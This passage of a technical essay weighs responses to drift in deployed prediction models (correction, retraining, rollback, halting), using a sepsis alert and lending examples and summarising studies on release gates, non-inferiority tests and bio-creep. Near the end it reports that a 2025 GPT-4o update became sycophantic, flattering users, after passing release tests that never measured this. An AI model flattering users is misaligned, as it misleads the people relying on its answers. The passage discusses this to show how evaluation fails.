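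BRIDGE has one author, Sunaryono, who both designed and evaluated it. Sunaryono fixed the plans before each run but kept them in the project's own records rather than an outside registry. All the clinical data are retrospective, and the gate does not cover drift after deployment.

On 1,400 simulated tasks, Sunaryono calculated with 95% confidence that at most 3.56% of accepted updates would be false improvements. This formal guarantee describes the procedure over many similar tasks, so it doesn't give a hospital the probability that its own retrained sepsis alert is worse than the old one.

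A cautious test can also reject good updates. BRIDGE let through only 34% to 80% as many updates with a worthwhile gain as the simple rule did. Rejecting a good update loses an improvement and, if the current model has drifted, prolongs the harm.

### Failing to find harm and showing safety

Under one rule, developers release an update unless the data show that it reduces performance by more than a set margin. Under a non-inferiority test, they release it only if the data show that any loss is smaller than the margin. The two rules usually agree when data are plentiful. When data are scarce, developers can prove neither claim, so they release nearly every update under the first rule and almost none under the second.

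Zhang and colleagues give an example in which an update loses 20 percentage points, the non-inferiority margin is 5 points and the measured loss is typically off by 10. The first rule would release this update 56% of the time, while the non-inferiority test would do so less than 0.1% of the time. A plan that requires "no statistically significant loss of sensitivity" uses the first rule, which a manufacturer could make easier to pass by including fewer patients.

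Zhang and colleagues apply the stricter test to "slices", groups of cases the developer defines in advance, such as wards or age bands. The update must pass in every slice, or the developer keeps the current model. In a simulation with 32 slices of 512 cases each, performance in one slice fell by slightly more than the margin. The update passed under the first rule in 99.7% of trials and under the non-inferiority test in 2.6%.

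Checking more slices made it harder to prove harm under the first rule, because statisticians usually require stronger evidence from each test when they run many, to avoid false alarms. The non-inferiority test needs no such adjustment, because a harmful update can get through only if it passes in the slice it harms, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

Requiring an update to pass in every slice can block good updates, because failing one slice by chance is enough to reject them. If a safe update had a 90% chance of passing in each of 32 independent slices, it would pass in all of them only about 3% of the time.

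Keeping the current model after a failed test avoids the risk of switching to a worse one, but because of drift, the hospitals would still miss 50 more cases a month than before.

### Too few patients

Subgroups are where a bad update is easiest to miss. Suppose one month's test data include 50 surgical patients with sepsis and the retrained alert catches 40 of them. Its measured sensitivity is 80%, with a standard error of

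√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.057

or 5.7 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 times that far on each side, from about 69% to 91%. If the alert's true sensitivity for surgical patients had dropped to 70%, it would still catch 40 or more of the 50 about 8% of the time.

More patients narrow the interval slowly, because halving its width takes four times as many. The last column below assumes that the subgroup supplies 50 of the hospitals' 500 monthly cases:

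| Septic patients tested | 95% interval around 80% | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 69% to 91% | 1 month |
| 200 | 74% to 86% | 4 months |
| 500 | 76% to 84% | 10 months |
| 2,000 | 78% to 82% | 3 years 4 months |

Running both versions on the same patients helps, since many patients are easy or hard for both. Suppose the two versions are equally good but give different results for 12% of septic patients, half in each direction. To have an 80% chance of showing that the new version loses no more than 2 points of sensitivity, the developers would need about 1,850 septic patients. Collecting that many would take under four months across all the hospitals' patients, but about three years in the surgical subgroup, and by then the patients may have changed again. With a margin of 5 points, the developers would need only about 300 septic surgical patients, which would take six months,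 but the test could pass an update that missed almost five more in every 100.

Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem in their experiments on real data. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and tested updates with a margin of 3 points and only 35 to 37 images of each digit. The gate rejected every update, including some from a set of runs in which further training had raised average accuracy. By the paper's formula, with a 5% error rate, an update would have needed a measured gain of about 38 points on every digit. The current model was already about 95% accurate, so no update could have passed. More efficient tests exist, but none can give much certainty with only about 36 images per digit.

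A manufacturer could pool patients from several hospitals for testing, but the pooled results could hide a failure at one of them. In *Beyond One-Time Validation*, Hellmeier, Brosien and colleagues (2024) argue for testing and adjusting a model repeatedly at each hospital, because patients, staffing and procedures differ. Some of them work for a medical device company. They accept that there may be too few cases to both test and adjust the model when outcomes are rare, and that the approach is practical only if hospitals can obtain confirmed diagnoses without much manual work.

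For small groups, a gate must therefore use a wide margin, take a long time or block nearly every update. A manufacturer should say which of these it chose, because finding no problem in surgical patients is weak evidence if only 50 of them had sepsis.

### Labelling only the disagreements

Where labels are expensive, developers can get more from each one by labelling only the patients on whom the old and new versions disagree. If both versions give the same answer for a patient, that patient's label can't show which version is more accurate. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) uses this fact in a two-stage test called DISCERN.

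In the first stage, both versions run on unlabeled live cases. If they disagree on fewer than 1% of cases, the new version's accuracy can't be more than one percentage point lower, whatever the true diagnoses are. If they disagree more often, reviewers label a random sample of the disagreements. The test then continues until it shows that the loss is within the margin or that the new version is worse. The developer can check the results at any time without weakening the guarantee.

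The saving depends on the disagreement rate, ρ, and the margin, ε. Leaving out smaller terms, the number of labels grows in proportion to

- ρ² / ε² for a test that labels only disagreements
- ρ / ε² for a test that labels cases at random

At a disagreement rate of 10%, the first therefore needs roughly a tenth as many labels as the second.

Balachandran tested DISCERN on 785 pairs of old and new models for text, documents and images. With a margin of 1 point, 56% of the tests on acceptable updates needed no labels. Those with too much disagreement for the first stage needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for random labelling. In the main experiments, DISCERN caught 98.6% of updates that lost at least 2 points and raised no false alarms.

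The 56% figure probably doesn't carry over to retraining after drift. Most of the harmless updates in those experiments changed almost nothing, with a typical disagreement rate of 0.05% or less, whereas the retrained sepsis alert in the earlier example changed the result for 120 of 500 septic patients. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) argues that a useful update is supposed to change decisions, so a test that relies on overall agreement can't certify it. The paper proposes that developers declare before training where the update may change decisions, and apply the label-free test everywhere else. For instance, the hospitals could declare that a retraining should affect only cancer wards, then check that alerts on other wards hardly changed.

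Overall accuracy is also the wrong measure for a rare condition. If the two alerts disagreed on 1% of 10,000 admissions, all 100 patients could be sepsis cases that the new version missed. Sensitivity would then fall by 20 points, while accuracy would fall by only 1. Without labels, developers could guarantee a loss of no more than 2 points of sensitivity only if the alerts disagreed on at most 10 of the 10,000 patients. Balachandran allows developers to give serious errors more weight, which tightens the limit in this way.

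The guarantee also depends on how reviewers choose cases. They may use a patient's readings, but not the outcome, to decide which disagreements to label. A hospital that added cases because families had complained would bias the result. Lenders also have no repayment records for applicants the old model refused.

### Losing one point at a time

Even if every test is sound, a model can get gradually worse over a series of updates, a problem called bio-creep. If each update to the sepsis alert is allowed to lose one percentage point of sensitivity against its predecessor, ten updates could lower sensitivity from 80% to 70%, as large a loss as drift caused. Also requiring each update to stay within one point of the original model on the same patients would stop the decline at 79%.

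The more updates are tested, the more likely it is that a bad one will pass by chance. If ten unacceptable updates each independently have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one gets through is about 40%. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) reports simulations of simple policies that test each update at a fixed error rate, for example by comparing it with the original or current version. These policies regularly led to bio-creep, a gradual decline in performance over successive approved updates.

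Feng and colleagues designed two alternatives that limit errors over the whole series. One controls the expected number of bad approvals, and the other controls the proportion of approvals that are bad. Both use a method called alpha-investing, in which each test uses up some of the permitted error and each successful approval restores some. In the simulations, these policies controlled bio-creep and still approved most of the useful updates that the simpler policies would have. The guarantees assume that the patient population and the source of data stay the same.

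Balachandran suggests a simpler error budget in which each test gets a smaller share than the last. With a total of 5%, the first update might get about 3.0%, the second 0.8% and the third 0.3%, and the series could continue indefinitely without exceeding the total. Later updates would need more evidence, though the requirement grows slowly. The budget limits wrong verdicts, but ten updates could still each lose one point and be correctly approved, so a manufacturer also needs a fixed comparison.

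### When the data keep changing

These guarantees cover the population that supplied the test data, and after drift the next patients may differ. *Available Guardrails* (2026) measured the effect of drift on a system that answers requests when it is confident enough and declines the rest. When the share of requests it wasn't built to handle rose to 30%, its precision (the share of its answers that were right) fell to 75%. Adjusting for the new mix restored precision to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. If the relation between input and outcome changed instead, unlabelled data could not show how to correct for the change. Monitoring detected a small shift of this kind within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

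Balachandran found a similar weakness in DISCERN. Its intervals should miss the true difference between two versions at most 5% of the time, but they missed a moving average of that difference 16% of the time when the data changed in sudden bursts. Restarting the calculation every 2,000 cases cut the miss rate to 6.5%. Frequent restarts leave a hospital with fewer patients in each test, which makes the subgroup problem worse.

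Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, offers a guarantee that allows for drift. The method runs several approval policies side by side, from one that approves every update immediately to one that never uses the model. As outcomes arrive, it gives more weight to the policies that have done well recently. The system can also abstain and leave a case to the fallback, at a fixed cost. Feng proves that the average loss over time, including the cost of abstaining, stays within

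cost of abstaining + margin

as long as the population changes by no more than a set amount at each step and the developer chooses suitable settings.

In a test on ten years of intensive-care records, the average loss of a model that was never updated rose from 0.08 to 0.10, the loss assumed for abstaining. Approving every quarterly retraining without testing it gave the lowest average loss, about 0.075, while Feng's method averaged about 0.08. Testing updates first had no benefit here because the drift was slow and the retraining reliable. In simulations where the population shifted just after an approval, Feng's method abstained more often after the shift.

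The guarantee is weaker than it appears. In Feng's simulations, the margin was 60% of the loss from abstaining, so the permitted average loss was 1.6 times that of never using the model. Because the guarantee covers only the average, losses in a single month could be much higher. The system also abstains at random rather than on the patients it finds hardest, which a hospital would struggle to explain to the people affected. The method needs representative outcome labels at every step and a known loss for the fallback, which many hospitals have never measured.

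Feng's result depends on the option to abstain. Without it, none of the approval policies Feng considered is necessarily safe under drift, and neither is keeping the original model unchanged. An acceptance gate for a drifting model therefore needs to allow a halt as well as a choice between the old version and the new one.

### Behaviour outside the tests

With enough data, a pre-release test can catch lower sensitivity, more false alarms, worse calibration or a decline in a specified group. Zhang and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover individual predictions, undiscovered subgroups or future shifts. A subgroup's average performance can also stay the same even when the updated model gets some cases wrong that the old model got right.

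Reviewers can spot some unexpected changes by looking at individual cases instead of averages. In the emergency-department study, adding laboratory results to the model nearly stopped it from flagging patients who had not had a blood test. A gate would have missed this unless someone had thought to define untested patients as a group. But a list of the admitted patients whom the updated model no longer flagged would have contained many without blood tests, and a doctor reading it might well have noticed. Such a list takes little work to produce, and no one has to guess the fault beforehand.

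A comparison of the old and retrained versions can reveal only the changes that the developers record. Suppose the retrained alert flags the same patients as before but fires six hours later. If the developers record one result per admission, the two versions will look identical, although patients could die because of the delay. Developers also can't learn from past data how nurses will respond to the new alert, or how it will handle a disease that has not yet appeared. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o passed its release tests because none of them measured sycophancy, and more test questions of the same kind would not have helped.

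Supporters of approval in advance can fairly reply that a regulator's review would also miss many of these failures. But a reviewer who sees the finished model can ask why its behaviour has changed, whereas a gate applies only tests written before the model existed. The argument for a gate is therefore strongest for small updates whose effects developers can list, and weakest for a full retraining of a complex model.

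### Evidence from live updates

A convincing study would apply a release gate to real updates before anyone knew how they would perform. Manufacturers would register the tests, margins and subgroups with an outside body, then follow each accepted update on new patients. They would also run the rejected updates silently to find out how many good ones the gate had stopped. The study could apply several gates to the same updates, including an ordinary holdout, to find out whether the more elaborate methods are worth using.

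The study would need many updates as well as many patients. Even if every accepted update turned out well, it would take 29 to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% are bad, and 59 to show that fewer than 5% are. A hospital that retrains one model a year would need at least 29 years to collect enough. The manufacturers of the 43 AI devices with PCCPs might together collect enough within a year or two, if most of them retrained annually and shared their results.

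When an accepted update later causes trouble, investigators should record whether the release tests measured the relevant behaviour but had too few cases to detect the fault, or didn't measure that behaviour at all. If most failures were missed because there were too few cases, larger test sets and stricter margins would strengthen the case for approval in advance. If many involved behaviour that no test measured, regulators would have reason to examine retrained models themselves, or to limit advance approval to smaller changes.

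## How costs and delays decide between the options

Release tests lower the chance of a bad update but can't remove it, so an operator still has to decide how much risk to accept. People who favour retraining stress the harm that drift does every month, while those who favour a correction, rollback or halt are more concerned about the harm a faulty new version could do. An operator can weigh the two by estimating how much harm each option would cause over time, including the weeks before a better model is ready.

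### Missed cases under each option

Suppose the hospitals expect these results from their 500 monthly cases of sepsis:

| Option | Missed cases a month |
|---|---|
| Keep the drifted alert | 150 |
| Correct its scores and threshold | 120 |
| Halt it and rely on staff | 200 |
| Retrain it, and the new version is sound | 90 |
| Retrain it, and the new version has a fault the tests missed | 250 |

If p is the chance of an undetected fault, the expected number of missed cases after retraining is

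90 × (1 − p) + 250 × p = 90 + 160p

Retraining beats keeping the drifted alert if p is below 37.5%. It beats the correction only if p is below 18.75%, because the correction achieves half the improvement that a sound retraining would. If rollback would bring missed cases back to the original 100, a sound retraining would prevent only 10 more, so retraining beats rollback only if p is below 6.25%.

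In general, the highest acceptable chance of a fault is

gain if sound / (gain if sound + loss if faulty)

Against the correction, the threshold is 30 / (30 + 130). *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (Katz, 2026) applies a rule of the same form to the related question of whether the current model is out of date. Under that rule, an operator should retrain if the probability that the model is stale exceeds the cost of a needless retraining divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of waiting with a stale model.

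A good release test can change which option is best by lowering p. If 30 of every 100 retrained versions have a serious fault, and the test stops 80% of the faulty versions and 10% of the sound ones, then 6 faulty versions and 63 sound ones would pass. That would lower p from 30% to 8.7% (6 in 69). The hospitals should then retrain instead of using the correction, unless they have an earlier version that would miss only 100 cases. The test doesn't protect against faults it doesn't measure.

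### False alarms

Nurses also have to answer false alarms, so the hospitals need to weigh false alarms against caught cases. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) derives the usual weight from t, the lowest risk at which staff would want to act. Each false alarm cancels out t / (1 − t) of a caught case. If staff would act at a risk of 5%, for example, 19 false alarms cancel out one caught case.

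The next table adds invented numbers of false alarms and converts them into equivalent numbers of missed cases at three exchange rates. It assumes that staff working without the alert would not investigate any extra healthy patients.

| Option | Missed cases | False alarms | Total harm at 40 false alarms per missed case | At 20 | At 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 150 | 1,200 | 180 | 210 | 270 |
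| Correct | 120 | 1,600 | 160 | 200 | 280 |
| Halt | 200 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Roll back to a sound version | 100 | 1,200 | 130 | 160 | 220 |
| Retrain, sound | 90 | 1,200 | 120 | 150 | 210 |
| Retrain, faulty | 250 | 1,200 | 280 | 310 | 370 |

The correction now looks less attractive because it catches more cases partly by raising more false alarms. At 40 to 1, retraining beats the correction if p is below 25%, and at 20 to 1 that limit rises to about 31%. At 10 to 1, halting the alert beats every other option, even a retraining that is certain to be sound.

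The exchange rate can therefore matter more than the fault rate, and choosing it is a value judgement that tests can't settle. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, a guide for researchers, advises choosing the risk threshold before the analysis, in discussion with clinicians and patients, and accepts that a range of thresholds may be reasonable. The hospitals would do best to agree on the range before drift occurs, because afterwards a team that wanted to retrain could pick whichever rate supported retraining.

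### The wait for a retrained model

A retrained alert might not help anyone for three months, even if training takes no time. The hospitals might need a month to collect recent admissions, two weeks to get the diagnoses, a month to run the new version silently on new admissions, and two more weeks to get those patients' diagnoses.

If the hospitals kept the drifted alert during those three months and then switched to a sound retrained version, they would miss 1,260 cases in a year (3 × 150 + 9 × 90). If they corrected the alert at once and never retrained it, they would miss 1,440. The delay lowers the limit on p from 18.75% to 12.5%, because the retrained version would have only nine months to make up for the extra cases missed in the first three.

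But the hospitals could do both, correcting the alert immediately and retraining it in the background. They would then miss 1,170 cases, and the limit on p would return to 18.75%. A quick correction is worth making even if the hospitals expect to replace the model, provided the correction is sound.

The calculation so far assumes that a faulty version stays in use for the rest of the year. Suppose instead that the hospitals discovered the fault after two months and went back to the corrected alert. A faulty retraining would then cause 260 extra missed cases (2 × 130), while a sound one would still prevent 270 (9 × 30). Retraining would be worthwhile if the chance of a fault were no higher than about 51%. Quick detection and a ready rollback can therefore strengthen the case for retraining as much as a lower fault rate would. They don't help with a fault that nobody notices, such as one that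 affects only a small group of patients.

Retraining is also less valuable if the new conditions won't last. During a four-month surge of unusual patients, the retrained alert would be in use for only one month before the usual mix of patients returned. It would save 30 cases at best, and the hospitals would then have a model fitted to the wrong population.

### Conditions that favour a halt

Judged by missed cases alone, keeping the alert is better than halting it, with 150 missed cases rather than 200. But halting it would remove 1,200 false alarms, or 24 for each additional missed case, so halting is better if staff would accept one more missed case to avoid 24 false alarms. If staff working alone would miss fewer than 150 cases, halting is better however false alarms are weighed against missed cases.

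A temporary halt can also be right when nobody yet knows how badly the alert has failed. It may have only drifted and be missing 150 cases a month, or it may be broken, with nurses missing 400 because they assume that no alert means no problem. Halting it for two weeks to investigate would add about 25 missed cases if it has only drifted and prevent about 100 if it is broken. The halt is the better choice if the chance that the alert is broken exceeds 20%.

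*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that applies this kind of caution when choosing among several responses. The system draws a random sample of recent cases, obtains their labels and calculates an upper bound on the current error rate. If the bound is within a set limit, the system can recalibrate the model, adapt it slightly, ask for more labels or do nothing. If the bound is higher, the system hands cases to a fallback such as a human reviewer, then schedules a rollback or retraining.

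The rule keeps the model in use only if the labels show that its error rate is within the limit, so too few labels can trigger a handoff even when the model is working. If reviewers found 15 errors in 100 sampled cases, a standard 95% upper bound (Hoeffding's) would be about 27%, which exceeds the paper's limit of 20%. At the same error rate, bringing the bound down to 20% would take about 600 labelled cases. The system checks the results repeatedly, so it needs a somewhat wider bound than this.

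The researchers tested the system on images of lymph-node tissue from different hospitals, among other data:

| Policy | Safety violations | Recovery time (steps) | Operating cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise alarms only | 46 | 210 | 3.2 |
| Hand off uncertain cases only | 14 | 160 | 9.8 |
| Retrain on a schedule | 9 | 96 | 41.5 |
| Adapt continuously | 3 | 74 | 58.0 |
| Bound the error rate, then choose a response | 0 | 62 | 24.6 |

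The same system without the error bound had seven violations, so the bound seems to account for much of the improvement. But Lamaakal and colleagues assumed the costs: 0.3 units for a handoff, 1.5 for a rollback and 12 for a retraining. Their safety rule also counts a handoff as safe however many mistakes the human reviewer makes. A hospital whose staff would miss 200 cases can't assume that handoffs are safe.

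### A test of graduated responses

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* gives the most thorough comparison of retraining, rollback and closer monitoring. It presents a policy that retrains only if three conditions hold. A statistical detector must have found drift, at least 70% of the training window must have labels, and the current model's accuracy must have fallen by a set amount. If there are signs of drift but any condition fails, the policy sends an alert, keeps the current model and increases monitoring.

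A retrained model then has to pass a two-stage canary test. It handles 20% of cases until 300 of them have labels, and then all cases until another 600 have labels, while the old model runs silently for comparison. The policy rolls back if the new model does clearly worse than the old one, if it does worse than always guessing the most common outcome, or if the inputs look corrupted. Otherwise, the new model becomes permanent only if there is some evidence that it is better.

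If a rollback happened because the new model performed poorly, the policy blocks retraining for a fairly short period, but lifts the block early if accuracy collapses and enough labels are available. If it happened because the inputs were corrupted, the policy does not lift the block early, and it treats the inputs as normal again only after 200 clean cases in a row.

The researchers scored each policy by its net utility:

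correct predictions − ρ × (retrainings + 0.05 × alerts + 0.2 × rollbacks)

Here ρ is the cost of one retraining, measured in wrong predictions. If ρ is 100, a retraining has to prevent 100 errors to break even.

They compared the policy with six rivals on 13 streams of data, which are long sequences of cases in time order. Eight were real, covering subjects such as electricity prices, flight delays and weather, and five were real streams with added drift or corruption. The rivals were:

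- never responding
- retraining at fixed intervals
- retraining whenever the detector found drift
- sending alerts but never retraining
- retraining on detection, with a canary and rollback
- retraining on detection only if the expected benefit exceeded the cost

The researchers predicted that their policy would do at least as well as the simpler ones everywhere, and much better when labels were scarce, retraining was expensive or inputs were corrupted. The prediction failed. When ρ was 1, either retraining at fixed intervals or retraining on every detection gave the best average result on every stream. Retraining cost so little that the gates mostly delayed useful updates.

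At higher costs, the graduated policy beat three common alternatives (fixed intervals, retraining on detection and no response) on four streams:

| Stream | Range of ρ in which the graduated policy beat all three |
|---|---|
| Electricity prices, with corruption followed by drift | 41 to 1,013 |
| Forest cover | 146 to 1,706 |
| Forest cover, with gradual drift added | 162 to 1,984 |
| Electricity prices, with abrupt drift added | 237 to 961 |

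Frequent retraining was better below each range, and doing nothing was better above it. The other nine streams had either no such range or no consistent one. The policy that weighed expected benefit against cost did better against the graduated policy, beating it on 10 of the 13 streams when ρ was 10 or less, and on seven even when ρ was 1,000.

Removing the canary from the graduated policy raised net utility at ρ = 1 on 11 of the 13 streams, lowered it on one and left it unchanged on the other. The canary had rejected many new models that would have helped. On the forest-cover streams, the policy retrained about 60 times with the canary and 99 times without it. Removing the canary also removed every rollback, so the comparison doesn't isolate the canary's effect, and the result could reverse if retraining cost more. The researchers had planned to measure how much harm the canary prevented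 per bad update, but they cancelled that test because the shorter streams had too few later cases.

Rollback also failed to protect the policy from subtle corruption. On a stream of flight data with faults too small for the input checks to detect, the policy rolled back after the corruption began in 22 of 30 runs. It still made about 25,800 fewer correct predictions, out of some 539,000, than retraining on every detection, partly because it trained on fewer labelled cases.

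The graduated policy avoided unnecessary retraining. On the five streams where the start of the added change was known, it retrained before that point only an eighth to a third as often as the policy that responded to every detection. Some of those early retrainings may have been justified, since the underlying data also contained real drift.

### Time for a full cycle of retraining

Label delay explains part of the graduated policy's weakness. The policy waits for labels three times, once for the training data and once in each canary stage. With the study's default settings, a full cycle took about 6,390 cases. If the data changed again before the cycle ended, the new model was already out of date.

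The results fit this explanation, but they cover only seven streams. On three streams, the cycle was shorter than the time between changes. On two of these, the graduated policy beat retraining on detection at ρ = 1, and on the third it did so once ρ exceeded about 64. On the other four streams, the cycle was too long, and the graduated policy did worse on three and about equally well on the fourth. One of the favourable results reversed with a different kind of model.

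For the sepsis alert, replacing silent running with two one-month canary stages would lengthen the wait from three months to four and a half. A lender that needed a year to learn how its loans turned out would spend three years just waiting for labels, so a canary that depends on repayment is hardly practical.

The length of the block on retraining matters for the same reason. The researchers built a stream in which drift began soon after a spell of corruption. In all 30 runs, a fixed block was still in force when the drift began, while a policy that waited for clean inputs was free to retrain. That policy reached 67.0% accuracy, compared with 62.5% for the fixed block. The researchers designed this stream after their original test didn't trigger the problem, so the result shows that the problem can happen but doesn't establish that it is common.

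### Why equal error costs mislead

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* scores all errors as equally bad, so its rankings are a poor guide to how patients would fare. The drifted sepsis alert makes 1,350 errors a month (150 missed cases and 1,200 false alarms), and a sound retrained version makes 1,290. An alert that never fired would miss all 500 sepsis cases each month but score better than either, because it would raise no false alarms.

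Lenders face the same difficulty. A bank may lose several thousand dollars when a borrower defaults, but only a few hundred in interest when it refuses someone who would have repaid. The refused applicant may lose the chance to buy a house, a loss that does not appear in the bank's accounts. The researchers say that unequal costs could change their rankings, but they did not test this, although their software allows for such costs.

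The choice of measure can greatly change how often a model is updated. In a small study of flight delays, Valli V and Ji (*Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, 2026) trained a policy to decide when to update a model. It made about 169 updates when the goal was accuracy and about eight when the goal was F1, a measure that focuses on finding the rarer outcome (here, delayed flights). The difference came entirely from the choice of measure. The underlying model was barely better than chance, so the study is weak evidence for the policy itself.

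ρ is also hard to estimate. If retraining, validating and approving the sepsis alert cost $200,000 and an average error cost $1,000, ρ would be 200, within the favourable range for three of the four streams. If the work cost $20,000, ρ would be 20, and frequent retraining would look better. A hospital that put a much higher price on a missed case would also get a low ρ. The score counts only average errors, however, so a low ρ would seem to favour constant retraining even though a new version might fail a group of patients the old one served well.

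### Forecasts, schedules and alarms

Other studies focus on when to retrain, on the assumption that retraining is the right response. In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) used the performance of earlier models to forecast how the current model and its possible replacements would perform. Their method adds the cost of retraining to the cost of expected errors and compares the total for retraining now with the total for waiting. It had the lowest overall cost on six of seven datasets and was a close second on the other.

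Its main advantage was that it responded to cost. On data about electricity prices, it retrained 2.5 times on average when retraining was cheap and 0.1 times when it was expensive. Methods that retrained whenever they detected a shift did so equally often in both cases. Regol and colleagues also derive a limit on how many retrainings can be worthwhile:

number of periods − √(relative cost of retraining / largest change in error rate between successive versions)

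The relative cost is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction wrong for a whole period. If the two costs are equal, and successive versions differ by at most one percentage point, the limit over ten periods is 10 − √(1 / 0.01) = 0, so the operator should not retrain at all. A hospital could make this quick check before starting an expensive project.

To be cautious, the method compares the 95th percentile of each option's cost instead of the average. With the sepsis figures, it would reject retraining whenever the chance of a fault exceeded 5%, because the 95th percentile would then be 250 missed cases. The limit based on averages was 18.75%. A hospital committee that feared a disaster more than a slow loss might prefer the stricter limit, but the committee would then keep a drifted model for longer. The forecasts also require data from several earlier models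 (the main experiments used data from seven earlier periods), which a hospital retraining its alert for the first time doesn't have.

In a larger study, *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) ran 3,933 simulations that limited the number of retrainings under each policy and delayed the arrival of each new model. When models stayed fixed between retrainings, retraining on a schedule did better than waiting for a warning. In simulated data with a sudden change, accuracy after the change was 70.3% with scheduled retraining, 61.8% when rising errors triggered retraining and 61.4% when a drift detector triggered it. The triggered policies did better only when conditions switched back and forth, and that difference was not statistically significant.

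The error-based trigger reacted to noise and used most of its retrainings before the drift began, while the detector often missed gradual change. Long waits for a new model could also disrupt schedules. If a new model took 520 steps to arrive and retraining was scheduled every 500, the system skipped every other retraining and unintentionally left half its retraining budget unused.

In Katz's simulations, a well-designed trigger had a lower combined cost than a tuned schedule in all 72 settings with drift, by about a third on average. Katz ran a second model that kept learning alongside the fixed one, and retrained when the two differed by an unusual amount for the fixed model's age. When nothing had changed, the trigger led to 1.4 retrainings over 200 periods, compared with 47 for the schedule. Unlike Dasari's triggers, Katz's had no limit on retrainings, and the simulated data matched the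 form of the model exactly, which real patient data would not.

Dasari found that if the model also learned a little from each new case, no retraining policy was better than not retraining by a meaningful margin in any of 54 comparisons. That result assumes that the outcome is known immediately after each prediction, which is never true of a loan. Continuous learning also changes the model with every case, so reviewers could never examine a version before it affected someone.

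In Dasari's tests on LendingClub loans, a fixed model's accuracy fell to 48.9%, compared with 70.4% for scheduled retraining. Shoeibi and colleagues, however, found that new models ranked LendingClub borrowers barely better than old ones. The results probably differ because Dasari added artificial drift to the loan data. Dasari's result therefore shows how much retraining can help after a severe change, but it is weak evidence of how often lenders face one.

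### A sequence for deciding

These studies don't support a single best response, but together with the arithmetic they suggest an order in which to consider the options:

1. **Cause.** If the data feed is faulty, the hospitals should repair it and not retrain. If the trouble began with an update, they should consider rollback first.
2. **Severity.** If the decline is sudden and large, or nobody can say how large it is, they should pause the affected uses while they investigate. A slow, small decline leaves time to compare the options.
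3. **Label supply.** A few recent outcomes may be enough to correct the scores but not to refit the model. If no outcomes have arrived since the drift began, a retrained model would only relearn the old patterns.
4. **Earlier version.** The hospitals should run it silently on current patients and find out why they replaced it. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* warns that an automatic rollback can quietly restore a model with the very faults that prompted the retraining.
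5. **Fallback.** They should compare the best version now available with staff working alone. If staff would do better, the alert should stay off until a better version is ready.

Retraining can go on in the background throughout, as long as the drift comes from a lasting change and the labels exist. The hospitals should release the new version only if its chance of a hidden fault is below the limit set by the best alternative and they can reverse the release quickly.

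For the sepsis alert, this would probably mean correcting the scores within weeks and replacing the model a few months later. A lender would have to rely on corrections and manual review for much longer.

### Inputs that are usually unknown

Most operators don't have the numbers needed for this calculation. The chance that a retrained model has a hidden fault is the hardest to estimate, because nobody has published a rate for clinical or credit models in use. Few hospitals have measured how many cases their staff would miss without the alert. Delayed labels make it hard to tell how badly the current model is doing, and nobody can be sure how long new conditions will last. Regol and colleagues add that the relative cost of retraining can be very difficult to estimate, although errors in that estimate did not greatly affect their method.

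Operators can still find out which unknowns matter by trying a range of values. If the chance of a fault is between 2% and 15%, retraining is better than the correction across the whole range, so a better estimate would not change that choice. But if a sound earlier version is available, the range includes the 6.25% limit for that option, so more testing could change the decision.

The hospitals can also estimate the value of more testing. With a 15% chance of a fault, retraining would lead to an average of 114 missed cases a month, against 120 for the correction. Delaying the release for another month of silent running would therefore add about six missed cases. If the extra month revealed every fault, the hospitals could use the retrained alert when it was sound and the corrected one when it was not, which would lower the average to 94.5. That would prevent about 20 missed cases in every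 later month that a fault would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Even a test that found only half the faults would make up for the delay within a month. *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling* develops formal methods for making such estimates when predicted risks are uncertain.

*Decision curve analysis* argues that hospitals should use whichever option has the better estimated net benefit, even if the difference is not statistically significant, because waiting for significance would delay useful models and harm patients overall. Hospitals would then use the remaining uncertainty to decide what data to collect next. This argument works well when the option is a correction, whose effects are easy to foresee. It is weaker for a retrained model, because the worst faults may be ones that the hospitals didn't measure and the estimate therefore leaves out.

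## What follows for frontier AI models

Unmeasured faults are an even bigger problem in a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The sepsis alert does one job, so hospitals can list most of the ways a retrained version might do it worse. People use a frontier model to write code, summarise medical records, answer borrowers' complaints and do many other things its developer has never tried. Developers also retrain these models mainly to add abilities, not to correct drift, so a hospital or bank may have to cope with an update it did not need.

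### Change plans for a general model

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) works because a medical device has a fixed intended use, so its maker can list a few changes and set a pass mark for each. A frontier model has no fixed use. Its developer can list a change such as "more training on code" but can't list everything the training will affect, and most of the model's answers never get a verdict as clear as a confirmed diagnosis.

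Some of the method still applies to frontier models. If OpenAI had released the changes in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o one at a time, it would have had only one change to reverse when the flattery appeared. Comparing each update with both the original version and the previous one would also help, because a frontier developer might issue ten updates in the time a hospital takes to retrain its alert once, so small losses would add up sooner. Rollback triggers carry over most easily, because a developer that runs the model on its own servers can reverse an update within a day or so.

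The argument against such a plan is that it would resemble the FDA's without giving the same protection. Suppose an update makes a model give dangerous advice once in every 10,000 answers, and the developer tests it on 3,000 questions. There is a 74% chance that the test produces no dangerous answers. The model would then pass, and at 100 million answers a day it would give dangerous advice 10,000 times a day. To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault even once, the developer would need about 30,000 questions, and they would have to resemble the ones that trigger it.

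Both sides have a point, and they disagree less if the plan covers a product instead of the model. A tool that drafts discharge notes has an intended use, so its maker can list changes and set pass marks for that use. A plan for the model behind the tool could still require named changes and a way to roll them back, but passing its tests would be little evidence of how well the model works for any particular use.

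### Narrow training with broad effects

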